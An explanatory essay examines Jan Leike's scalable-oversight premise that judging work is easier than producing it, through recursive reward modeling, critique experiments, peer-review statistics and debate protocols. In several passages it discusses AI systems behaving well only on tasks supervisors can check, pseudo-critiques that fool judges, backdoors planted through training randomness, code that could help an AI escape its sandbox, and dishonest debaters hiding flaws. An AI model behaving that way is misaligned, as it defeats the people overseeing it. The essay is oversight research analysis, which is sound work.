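# "Evaluation is easier than generation": the premise of Jan Leike's scalable oversight plan

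## What the premise says and which plan rests on it

"Evaluation is easier than generation" means that for many important tasks, judging work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of the idea. He argues that it lets people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, directing work they could not have done. Since 2018 he has built several proposals on this premise in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. The most ambitious would have AI systems do alignment research and people judge the results.

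The problem Leike wants to solve comes from how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these judgements to predict how a person would rate outputs nobody has rated. The developers then train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works well as long as the tasks are easy to judge. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, and people preferred it to a model a hundred times larger that had not been trained with RLHF.

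Those scores all ultimately depend on a person's ability to tell a good output from a bad one. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and two colleagues called this a "fundamental limitation" of RLHF. People cannot find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a system that learns from their ratings may learn to tell them what they want to hear. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, drew the problem as a graph. The difficulty of tasks AI can do rises with progress, while the difficulty of tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. He expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross.

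### Assumption 2

Leike's way past that point dates from his years at DeepMind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases its proposal on two assumptions. Assumption 1 is that a system can learn what its user wants accurately enough. Assumption 2 is the premise: for many tasks people want solved, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior".

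The word "many" in the premise means that a counterexample from one field does not refute it, but also that anyone who relies on it has to show that it holds for their task. The word "outcomes" means that a person has to judge only the result, not the steps that led to it. Someone can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves won it, and the training algorithm assigns credit to the moves. A system trained this way can become better than the people who judge its results. Teaching by demonstration requires people who know how to do the task, and a system that copies them typically does not get far beyond them.

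"Easier" is defined more loosely. Leike and colleagues let it refer to labor, effort or the number of insights required, and they also point to computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A task can be easier in one of these senses but not in another. Refereeing a paper may take an afternoon when writing it took a year, but seeing that its central argument fails may still require an insight as deep as any in the paper. Saving labor is not enough for supervision, because a verdict is useful only if it is right.

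In the 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues make an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. If a system answers "yes" when someone asks whether a bridge will hold, checking the answer means working out whether the bridge will hold, which was the original task. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. This helps only if the system can give an explanation that a person can follow.

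The exception probably matters more than its brief treatment suggests, because supervisors often have to answer a yes-or-no question themselves, namely whether an output is good. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the whole supervision problem this way, as sorting outputs into two classes without access to the right answers. If an AI assistant replied only "good" or "bad", the person would have nothing to check, which is a good reason to have assistants point out specific flaws.

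### Recursive reward modeling

Some outcomes are too hard for a person to evaluate without help. Leike and colleagues gave the examples of machine code, large corporate networks and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, which has delayed effects. For such tasks they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants are trained with human feedback and then help people evaluate the next, more capable system.

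Suppose a system, A1, writes research plans and proposes an experiment to test whether a new training method makes a chatbot more honest. The person in charge finds the plan sensible but cannot tell whether it would work. An assistant, A2, reads the plan and names its largest weakness, which is that half of the test questions also appear in the training data, so the chatbot could pass from memory. The person checks the questions, confirms the objection, judges how serious it is and lowers the plan's score. That score goes into A1's reward model, and A1 learns to write plans that withstand such objections. The person's verdict on the objection also trains A2, which earns reward for finding weaknesses that turn out to be real and serious.

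This exchange relies on the premise twice. First, confirming a weakness has to be easier for the person than discovering it. Second, A2's job of finding a flaw in a finished plan has to be simpler than A1's job of writing a good one. Otherwise A2 would be as hard to supervise as A1 and wouldn't help the person. Leike said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview with Filan, that because evaluation is easier than generation, the assistant has the simpler task and so should be easier to align.

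Sometimes the person cannot confirm the weakness either. A2 might object that the plan's statistical test will produce false positives, and support this with a long simulation. A third assistant, A3, then looks for mistakes in the simulation to help the person judge A2's objection. The premise has to hold here too. Checking A3's findings must be easier for the person than producing them, and A3's task must be easier than A2's. Training goes in the reverse order, starting with the assistant whose work people can judge alone and ending with A1.

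Leike and colleagues put the scheme into logical notation. Let $\varphi(x)$ mean that the person approves plan $x$. Without an assistant, A1 has to find a plan that makes $\exists x\,\varphi(x)$ true, which says that there is some plan the person approves. Now let $\varphi(x,y)$ mean that plan $x$ stands up to objection $y$. With A2 in place, the statement becomes

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

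or, in words, there is a plan that stands up to every objection. Each further assistant adds another "there is" or "for all". Basically every formal statement that mathematicians care about has this shape, with a finite number of alternations, and Leike and colleagues took that as a sign that the method could cover a very general range of tasks. The analogy is loose, though. A real A2 raises the strongest objection it can find, while the formula demands that the plan survive the strongest one there is.

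They also compared the argument for trusting the whole hierarchy to a proof by induction. People align the simplest assistant directly, and each aligned assistant lets them align the next system, so every system in the chain is aligned. An induction fails if any step fails. Suppose people cannot tell real weaknesses from ones that merely sound damning. A2 is then rewarded for objections that sound damning, the person grades A1's plans using those objections, and A1 learns to satisfy a bad critic. Adding a more capable system on top does not fix this, because its training signal passes through the faulty level. Filan asked Leike whether training might settle on "pseudo-critiques" that sound good to people. Leike called the concern valid and one of the key things to figure out. He proposed measuring how often this happens by deliberately training deceptive models and seeing whether the oversight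 catches them.

The 2018 paper left open whether a narrow assistant's small mistakes grow as they pass up the chain, or whether a better set-up, such as several assistants that check one another, could reduce them. Together, the assistants also have to check everything that matters about an output, since the system in training may push any unchecked aspect in an arbitrary direction.

Leike's main worry in his 2023 talk was knowing when to trust the assistant. After a few levels, the assistant is doing work that people cannot evaluate directly. A capable system might also know much better than its supervisors which tasks they can check. It could then behave well on those and do as it likes on the rest. Leike said he did not know how people would establish which level a task is on.

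### From aligning any system to automating alignment research

In 2018, Leike and colleagues wanted a training method that would work for agents with superhuman performance in a wide variety of domains, without costing more or performing worse than other methods. They also warned that their proposal was not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

By 2022 Leike had a plan with a smaller target. In his December essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he wrote that he had pictured a once-and-for-all solution to alignment until the rise of large language models. He now thought people needed only a "minimal viable product", an automated alignment researcher that works at about the level of human experts while people judge the results. OpenAI's statement of its approach, published that August, had the same goal as its last step. The company would train AI systems with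 human feedback, then train them to assist human evaluation, and finally train them to do alignment research, with human researchers spending more and more of their time reviewing that research.

The smaller target is less demanding in several ways. The system only has to be aligned well enough for one job, can know little about biology or human society, and can work without an internet connection. The alignment tax, meaning the extra cost or lost performance accepted for a system people can trust, also matters less than it did in 2018, because a research system for in-house use does not have to compete in a market. The recursion only has to go far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, rather than continue indefinitely.

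However, the plan needs the premise to be true of alignment research in particular, whereas a general method could fail in some domains where judging is difficult and still be worth having. Leike conceded in the same essay that recursive reward modeling won't work well on tasks where evaluation isn't easier. Mistakes would also be more serious, because the research would inform how developers build the next generation of AI systems, which gives a misaligned AI doing the research a route to power. Leike therefore asked for more intense scrutiny of its output.

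He told Filan that part of the job is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as implementing and running experiments and looking at the results, and that he expected the wider field to automate this anyway. His own team's task was to automate the rest, which meant deciding which experiments would improve oversight, or what to do next after finishing a paper. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks so that the output of the remaining people would multiply. He also acknowledged that experts disagree a lot about which directions are promising, so judges have the least basis for evaluating the part of the work that his team most wanted to automate.

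Leike would give the system small, self-contained tasks and have people rate each suggestion without waiting for the project to finish. But Assumption 2 is about outcomes, and someone who rates a proposed research direction has to guess at its outcome. People may well be good at judging finished research and bad at judging proposals.

Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, and in July 2023 the company announced a team to carry out the plan within four years. According to *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023), the team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use it to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. In May 2024, less than a year later, both leaders resigned and OpenAI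 disbanded the team. Leike joined Anthropic the same month "to continue the superalignment mission" (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised share; OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

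The plan changed little with the move. In his July 2024 talk, Leike described it as a series of steps to higher levels of capability. Training on alignment research written by people gets a system to a certain level. Having people judge the system's research instead of writing their own should get it further, provided that judging is easier. The next step is to give the judges AI assistants. Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's judgements and ends up better than the supervisor, might improve the system further. The Superalignment plan also included checks that depend less on the premise, such as searching a model's internals for signs of problems.

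Researchers have since begun to build such systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on failures that public benchmarks already measure. Most alignment research has no such benchmark. In the 2024 talk, Leike acknowledged that what counts as good or correct alignment research is "a really difficult question" and that there is often no ground truth to train on, but he claimed that people can judge this research more easily than they can produce it.

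## Leike's case that judging is easier than producing

Leike made his fullest argument for the premise in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He gave examples from five domains (formal problems, sports and games, consumer products, jobs and academic research) and argued that alignment research is probably like them. He thought the examples were "gesturing very heavily" towards this conclusion rather than proving it.

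### Formal problems

The claim is most precise in computer science. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in reasonable time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Suppose someone wants to find values for 100 true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to try, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula.

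However, NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so its existence doesn't show whether a new kind of problem belongs in it. The advantage of checking also depends on having a solution to check. If a system reports that no combination works, nobody knows a comparably quick way to confirm that in general.

A mathematical result from July 2026 is about as favorable to Leike as an example could be. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that take in several numbers and return the same number of outputs, each computed by a polynomial. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so two different inputs can never give the same output. Monash Lens' *‘hello there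 the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* relates how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5. The map fits on three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}
$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which anyone who knows some calculus can work out. Substituting the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives (−1/4, 0, 0) both times, so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a map like this could have been a polynomial of degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients had to be zero at once, while a general polynomial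 of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

So people can sometimes judge a result from an AI system in minutes, without trusting the system, even if mathematicians had failed to find that result for 87 years. But a counterexample to a precise conjecture is the easiest case, because the conjecture specifies what would refute it. Leike suggested a theorem-proving engine, with a proof checker to confirm its output, as an example of a fairly safe AI system that would speed up alignment work based on formal mathematics. People would still have to judge whether a theorem is relevant to the AI system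 they are building.

### Games, products and jobs

Leike argued that any sport or game worth watching has to be easier to judge than to play. The audience needs to see who is ahead and who is making impressive moves, while playing well has to be hard enough for the best players to stand out. The argument is convincing for games, but partly because people choose to watch games they can follow, and nobody chose the problems of alignment for being easy to follow.

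Consumer products are a better comparison because buyers are limited to what the market offers. Comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, even on vague qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. Leike also gave a counterexample, nutritional supplements. Buyers cannot tell without expensive lab equipment whether a pill contains what the label promises. Producers have little reason to supply quality that judges can't see, so low-quality products often flood the market.

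Leike's argument about jobs is that employers cannot afford to spend as long evaluating people's work as those people spend doing it. If quicker evaluation were useless, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that didn't bother with evaluation should outcompete those that did. His argument only needs evaluation to be useful, and he did not claim that it is perfect. It does assume that competition weeds out useless management practices, which is debatable. Employers can also wait to see whether a product sells or a bridge stays up, while someone reviewing a proposal for aligning a powerful AI system may not be able to wait for results. Leike was less confident about harder judgements, such as those about economic policy. When asked about institutions at the 2023 talk, he said he didn't know whether people have a good system for figuring out what good policy is.

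### The peer-review figures

Academic research is the closest of the five domains to alignment research. Leike's evidence here comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference where committees of researchers decide which papers to accept. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each), a ratio of about 83 to 1. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions. Leike called this "an incredibly high agreement rate" for so little effort.

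The hours are rough and leave out the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers, but the ratio would still be about 17 to 1 if reviewing took five times as long. The agreement figure needs more care. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, reported what happened when they sent 882 submissions to two committees each, without telling the committees. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, and they split on 203. The full set of outcomes follows from those totals:

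| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---:|---:|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees did agree on 679 of the 882 papers, or 77%. But 580 of those agreements were on papers that neither accepted, and two committees that turn down most papers will often agree by luck. The average acceptance rate was 22.7%. Had both committees accepted papers at random at that rate, the expected agreement would have been

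$$0.227^2 + 0.773^2 \approx 0.649$$

or about 65%. (With the round figure of one paper in four accepted, it would be 62.5%.) The real committees got about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A paper that one committee accepted had roughly an even chance with the other, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the later paper on the experiment, accordingly estimates that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference reran its reviews.

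Leike also cited 94% agreement on the papers that committees picked for oral or spotlight presentations. This figure is almost uninformative, because committees picking the same numbers of papers at random would also have agreed about 94% of the time. One committee picked 29 papers and the other 25, with only 3 in common, so most of the agreement was on papers that neither picked. Leike's comparison with OpenAI's labelers, who agree 70–80% of the time, also ignores chance agreement. If a labeler is choosing between two outputs, chance agreement is about 50%, lower than at NeurIPS, so 77% would be a better result for labelers than for the committees.

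Leike asked whether people would count it against his view if reviewers agreed no more often than chance would predict. They probably should, so the better-than-chance result counts in his favor, though less than it would if the 77% figure were taken at face value. Some of the disagreement was also harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the senior reviewers of papers with split decisions, 48% of responses described a borderline paper that could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or closely related earlier work.

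None of this measures whether the decisions were correct. If every paper has a right decision, one committee must be wrong each time the two split, so a 23% disagreement rate means the average committee errs on at least 11.5% of papers. The error rate could be much higher, because both committees can make the same mistake. For example, both might be impressed by a fashionable method, or neither might have time to rerun the experiments. Adding reviewers does little to reduce these shared errors, though it helps with random ones.

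### Could a human solution convince anyone?

Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince others to use the solution, because those people couldn't tell whether it was any good. Every developer of advanced AI would have to solve the problem for itself. So if the premise is false, it is a serious problem for research done entirely by people as well.

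This is a fair reply to anyone who wants people to do the research and assumes that good work will be recognized. But it isn't evidence for the premise, since good alignment research may be hard to recognize, and the disagreement among experts that Leike acknowledges suggests that some of it is. The conclusion is also a bit too strong, because even if checking a solution took as long as finding it, a developer could still decide that a year of checking was worth it.

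The bigger weakness is that people might judge human research well enough and still fail on research by AI. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound papers and 5% of flawed ones. If half of the papers that people submit are sound, about 95% of the approved papers will be sound. If an AI system produces papers in bulk and only one in a hundred is sound, only about 15% of the papers the reviewer approves will be sound, even at the same error rates.

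Training on the reviewer's approval could make this worse, because the system is rewarded whenever a flawed paper gets through. A commenter on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* objected to Leike's plan on these grounds, arguing that selecting for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for strategies that fool the reviewer. Human authors also want their papers accepted, but they aren't adjusted thousands of times against the same judge.

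Leike accepted much of this. He wrote that people can over-optimize any stand-in measure of research quality, pushing it until it no longer tracks quality. The result would be alignment research that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed. He answered that some measures may still be useful to optimize "for a while". That seems right, but the plan then depends on noticing when optimizing a measure stops being useful.

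### Does AI help people judge?

Leike's plan gives the judges AI assistants, so their unaided performance is only part of the evidence. In an early test by his team at OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries. They asked people to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of stories and articles, and showed some of them eight critiques written by a model. The people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the model, they found something to criticize 78% of the time, compared with 54% for people working alone.

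Those extra criticisms could have been spurious, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without assistance and 45% of the time with it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged the other criticisms, and found about the same share valid with assistance (71%) as without (73%). This is good evidence that the critiques helped, but the assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

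Researchers want to test oversight on tasks that are too hard for people to judge, but nobody knows the right answers to those tasks. In his 2023 talk, Leike proposed to get around this problem by taking a real answer, deliberately making it worse, and running a randomized trial to see whether people with AI help can find the planted flaw. It was the one idea he wanted the audience to remember. An audience member pointed out that an AI assistant might detect that someone had altered the text without understanding what was wrong with it. Leike agreed that removing signs of the alteration could be difficult.

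Saunders and colleagues acknowledged their test's limits. Summaries are not very hard to judge (the task took people up to about ten minutes), and the biggest gain was in finding minor flaws. They had also trained the model to imitate human-written critiques rather than rewarding it for persuading people, so it was unlikely to produce the misleading critiques that such a reward might encourage.

They also measured what they called the discriminator-critique gap, the difference between how well a model can tell that an answer is flawed and how well it can point out the flaw to a person. The model wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, with people judging how serious the criticisms were. If choosing by the estimates gives better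 answers than choosing by the critiques, the model may be detecting problems it isn't explaining.

The researchers found such a gap on summaries, and it stayed about the same size as models got larger. It also appeared on a logic task but was reversed on addition and reading comprehension. Leike thought the gap on summaries was surprisingly small, though he found it worrying that it did not shrink with model size. Unexplained flaws may not account for the whole gap, because a model might recognize a careless person's writing style and mark the answer down without finding anything wrong with it.

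### Criticizing the critique

Recursive reward modeling relies on judgement getting easier each time another assistant checks the previous one's work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They recruited 32 graduates to work on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 in each of five subjects. Some participants answered a question directly. Others read two of those answers, criticized them and gave their own answer. A third group read two of the critiques and the original answers, then answered the question too.

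Accuracy rose at every step. But someone at the third step benefits from the work of four other people, so Wen and colleagues also took majority votes among people at the earlier steps, with total effort held equal. The last column gives the better of the two votes for each subject.

| Subject | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote with equal effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
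| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

With 64 questions in a subject, each one is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so criticizing critiques beat the best vote by one question or less in every subject except mathematics. Participants got faster at the third step in four of the five subjects and were at least as confident in all five, so the work probably took less effort. There is much weaker evidence that criticizing critiques made their verdicts more accurate than a vote that took the same effort overall.

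The researchers then had people judge answers and critiques written by two AI models, on harder questions where the models outperformed them. This is closer to the situation Leike cares about, and AI help made a big difference. On an exam for English majors, people scored 34% alone and 67% after reading the larger model's answers. Adding critiques had less effect. The score fell to 64% with that model's critiques and rose to 72% with its critiques of critiques. In the other three combinations of model and exam, critiques helped but critiques of critiques made people less accurate. The researchers had also removed the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and the ones it always gets wrong are where a supervisor most needs to be able to overrule it.

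When AI models did all the judging, critiques mostly failed to improve on the first answers. In a test on difficult questions, Qwen2.5-14B, a small model by 2026 standards, reached the right answer 98% of the time when both answers it was criticizing were right, 1% when both were wrong, and 56% when only one was right. It nearly always accepted the answers when they agreed and did little better than chance when they didn't. A newer model might do much better, but a supervisor would want evidence of that before letting models check one another.

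### Leike's own exceptions

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike listed cases where the premise fails. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell from the encrypted data alone that the picture contains a dog. In both cases the producer has something that the judge lacks. Sometimes the producer can share it, as with the encryption key, which makes the picture easy to check. When Leike raised signatures in his 2023 talk, an audience member pointed out that anyone can verify a digital signature, while forging one without the secret key is very hard.

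Work designed to deceive the judge is a more serious exception for Leike's plan. He noted that even superhuman Go programs have simple exploits, so great skill at a task doesn't protect a judge from inputs chosen to defeat it. He also described a way to sabotage alignment research. An attacker who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. A reviewer who doesn't know this trick could read the training code and miss the flaw. Leike thought deceptive work might still be easier to evaluate than to produce, but he did not claim to know.

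He was also unsure how much of the advantage remains when judges cannot try things out. Programmers normally check code partly by running it. But if the code might help an AI system escape its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, people have to review it before they run it. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary program will do. Leike wrote that it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find a hidden flaw in it. Since so much alignment work is ordinary machine learning engineering, this exception could apply to much of what an automated alignment researcher produces.

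## Where judging can be harder than producing

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is no evidence that checking is easy in general, because it includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. As an example of a task where checking is harder, he gave writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Such a program can be a single line, such as an instruction to print "hello", but no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

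Commenters under the post pointed out that the comparison is a bit lopsided, because the producer needs only one program of their choice, while the checker has to handle every program anyone could write. Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF with Leike and others, replied that a checker can refuse the hard cases. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for better measuring instruments. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can say "try again" if they get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only when it finds one.

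Wentworth answered that this deals with borderline cases but not with an adversary, who looks for work that will wrongly seem clear to the checker. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that by the same standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud. That is a good answer for ordinary work, where a decent chance of getting caught deters most people, but it is less reassuring for research that determines how developers train the next AI system, since a single accepted flaw could do great damage.

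### One flaw and no flaws

Christiano accepted that it is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, because an attacker can hide the hole in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. His solution was to apply the premise again. People can usually confirm a hole once someone points to it, so AI critics can search for holes and leave people to check what they find.

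This works for one kind of claim but not for its opposite. Let $F(x,y)$ mean that $y$ is a flaw in the piece of work $x$. The two claims are then

$$\exists y\,F(x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\forall y\,\neg F(x,y)$$

or, in words, "there is a flaw here" and "there is no flaw anywhere". A single example proves the left-hand claim. No single example proves the right-hand one, and that is the claim people need before they act on a piece of research. Another commenter objected to Christiano on these grounds. An AI system reports a problem, people fix it, the system reports another, and the cycle never gives anyone a reason to believe that the work now does what they want. When the critic finally reports nothing, it may have run out of flaws or only out of ability.

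A critic's silence can still be useful evidence if people know how often the critic misses flaws. Suppose half of all research plans have a fatal flaw and a critic finds it 90% of the time. About 9% of the plans it doesn't object to are still flawed. Adding more critics reduces that figure only if they catch flaws that the others miss. People could estimate the miss rate by planting flaws, as Leike proposed, but the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted flaws resemble real ones.

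Christiano asked for a counterexample to his claim, such as a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone has shown it to them. Someone replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common. Christiano countered that people could look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and could settle disputes about software by carrying out the attack. He had looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and he thought laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This supports his view that people can confirm flaws, but it doesn't help with flaws that no critic reports.

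### Knowledge without a justification

Some things are hard to judge because the producer knows something that the judge doesn't. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second. But as far as anyone knows, a judge who sees only the result has to factor it to confirm that it is a product of exactly two primes, and that takes impractically long with standard methods. If the producer also supplies the factors, the judge can easily multiply them and run a standard test to confirm that each one is prime.

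An AI system may be unable to report what it knows, or may choose not to. Researchers call the problem of getting this knowledge out of the system "eliciting latent knowledge". In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike discussed a hypothetical system that predicts biological processes in detail but struggles to explain them. People could use it to design a drug, but even with similarly capable assistants, they couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and the trials would miss very slow-acting side effects.

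Leike's answer is to discard work that comes without evidence. Suppose a system writes code that relies on an "intuition" that some number is prime. The AI assistant points out that nothing supports this, and people throw out the code. They don't have to know whether the intuition was right or the system was trying to sneak in a bug, because they would throw out the code either way.

This approach imposes an alignment tax, which Leike admitted could be substantial. People would have to use slower code that they can check, or do the task themselves, even when the system had a better answer. He thought that automated alignment research could tolerate this tax, and he took the small discriminator-critique gap as a sign that little of the models' knowledge went unexpressed. Still, the tax grows as a system gains knowledge that it can't explain. A good researcher's sense of which experiment to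 run next is often hard to put into words, so a strict demand for evidence could rule out a lot of useful advice about what to work on. Leike wrote that choosing projects was probably the part of the work he would least like to entrust to models without confidence in their alignment.

### Arguments too long to check

Discarding unsupported work doesn't help when the producer supplies an enormous amount of support. Researchers found this problem while testing debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Each debater can challenge any step in the other's argument, in the hope of narrowing a complicated dispute to a point simple enough for the judge to settle. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal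 error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater shows that a reliable primality test classes the number as composite. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest argument must be wrong but that it is hard to tell which.

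Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to fool judges. Leike also thought that people could supervise the task, because someone can explain to them how primality tests work. The physics questions in the debates were more worrying, because Barnes and Christiano could construct a dishonest argument for every one of them that looked no different from an honest one. Two of the honest arguments ran to about 30 statements each, with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final statement was whether it was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. That difference is easy to overlook, but if 30 steps each have an independent 96% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is only about 29%.

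Earlier researchers concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a debater to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it fails only when it contains many flaws. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed debate rules that rely on robustness. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each of these a probability. The prover then has to pick one of the probabilities and show that it is too high, or show that it is too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither system can find it, the prover loses. The researchers proved that an honest estimator can win on average without much more computing power than a dishonest prover. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of them later found and fixed.

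The rules also reject some correct arguments, those that would fail if any one step were wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a topic are correct and support it, and an AI system says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of those 66 must be misreported or wrong. Checking ten of the 66 at random will turn up a bad one more than 95% of the time. But if the system says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn it, and a checker may have to read all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the opponent can win the debate by pointing out that the claim is this sensitive.

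The number $\rho$ expresses this, and it is 4 when two-thirds of the papers are supposed to support the claim. An opponent who picks a paper at random then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a lie. If the debate continues through $d$ levels of smaller and smaller claims, the chance of reaching a false one is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With three levels, that is 1 in 64. Reading everything would mean checking $99^3$ claims, or nearly a million.

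Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do better in general if people's judgements are treated as a black box, which answers questions but has no known internal structure. The proofs give a precise version of Leike's answer, in which people discard whatever they can't check and accept the loss of some good work, but they assume that the human judge is reliable on the small questions at the end of the debate.

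### Selecting for approval

Wentworth also objected, in a comment on Leike's post *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, that training on people's approval rewards work that fools them. In his view, evaluation isn't easier than generation when over-optimization is the main problem.

Christiano thought that whether evaluation is much easier than generation depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he saw recognizing good work as far easier than producing it. He thought that in other fields everything rests on complicated judgements, and he put alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth replied that evaluation is easy where people have robust mathematical definitions of what they are studying, which alignment doesn't have yet. Christiano responded that recognizing a good definition is also easier than coming up with one.

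Wentworth then argued that, of all possible ten-page documents that would look like good alignment proposals to a human judge, only a small fraction would be good. Another commenter illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If $2^{200}$ possible proposals look promising and $2^{100}$ of those are correct, then a promising proposal picked at random has about a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance of being correct, and selecting more strongly for looking promising does not improve those odds.

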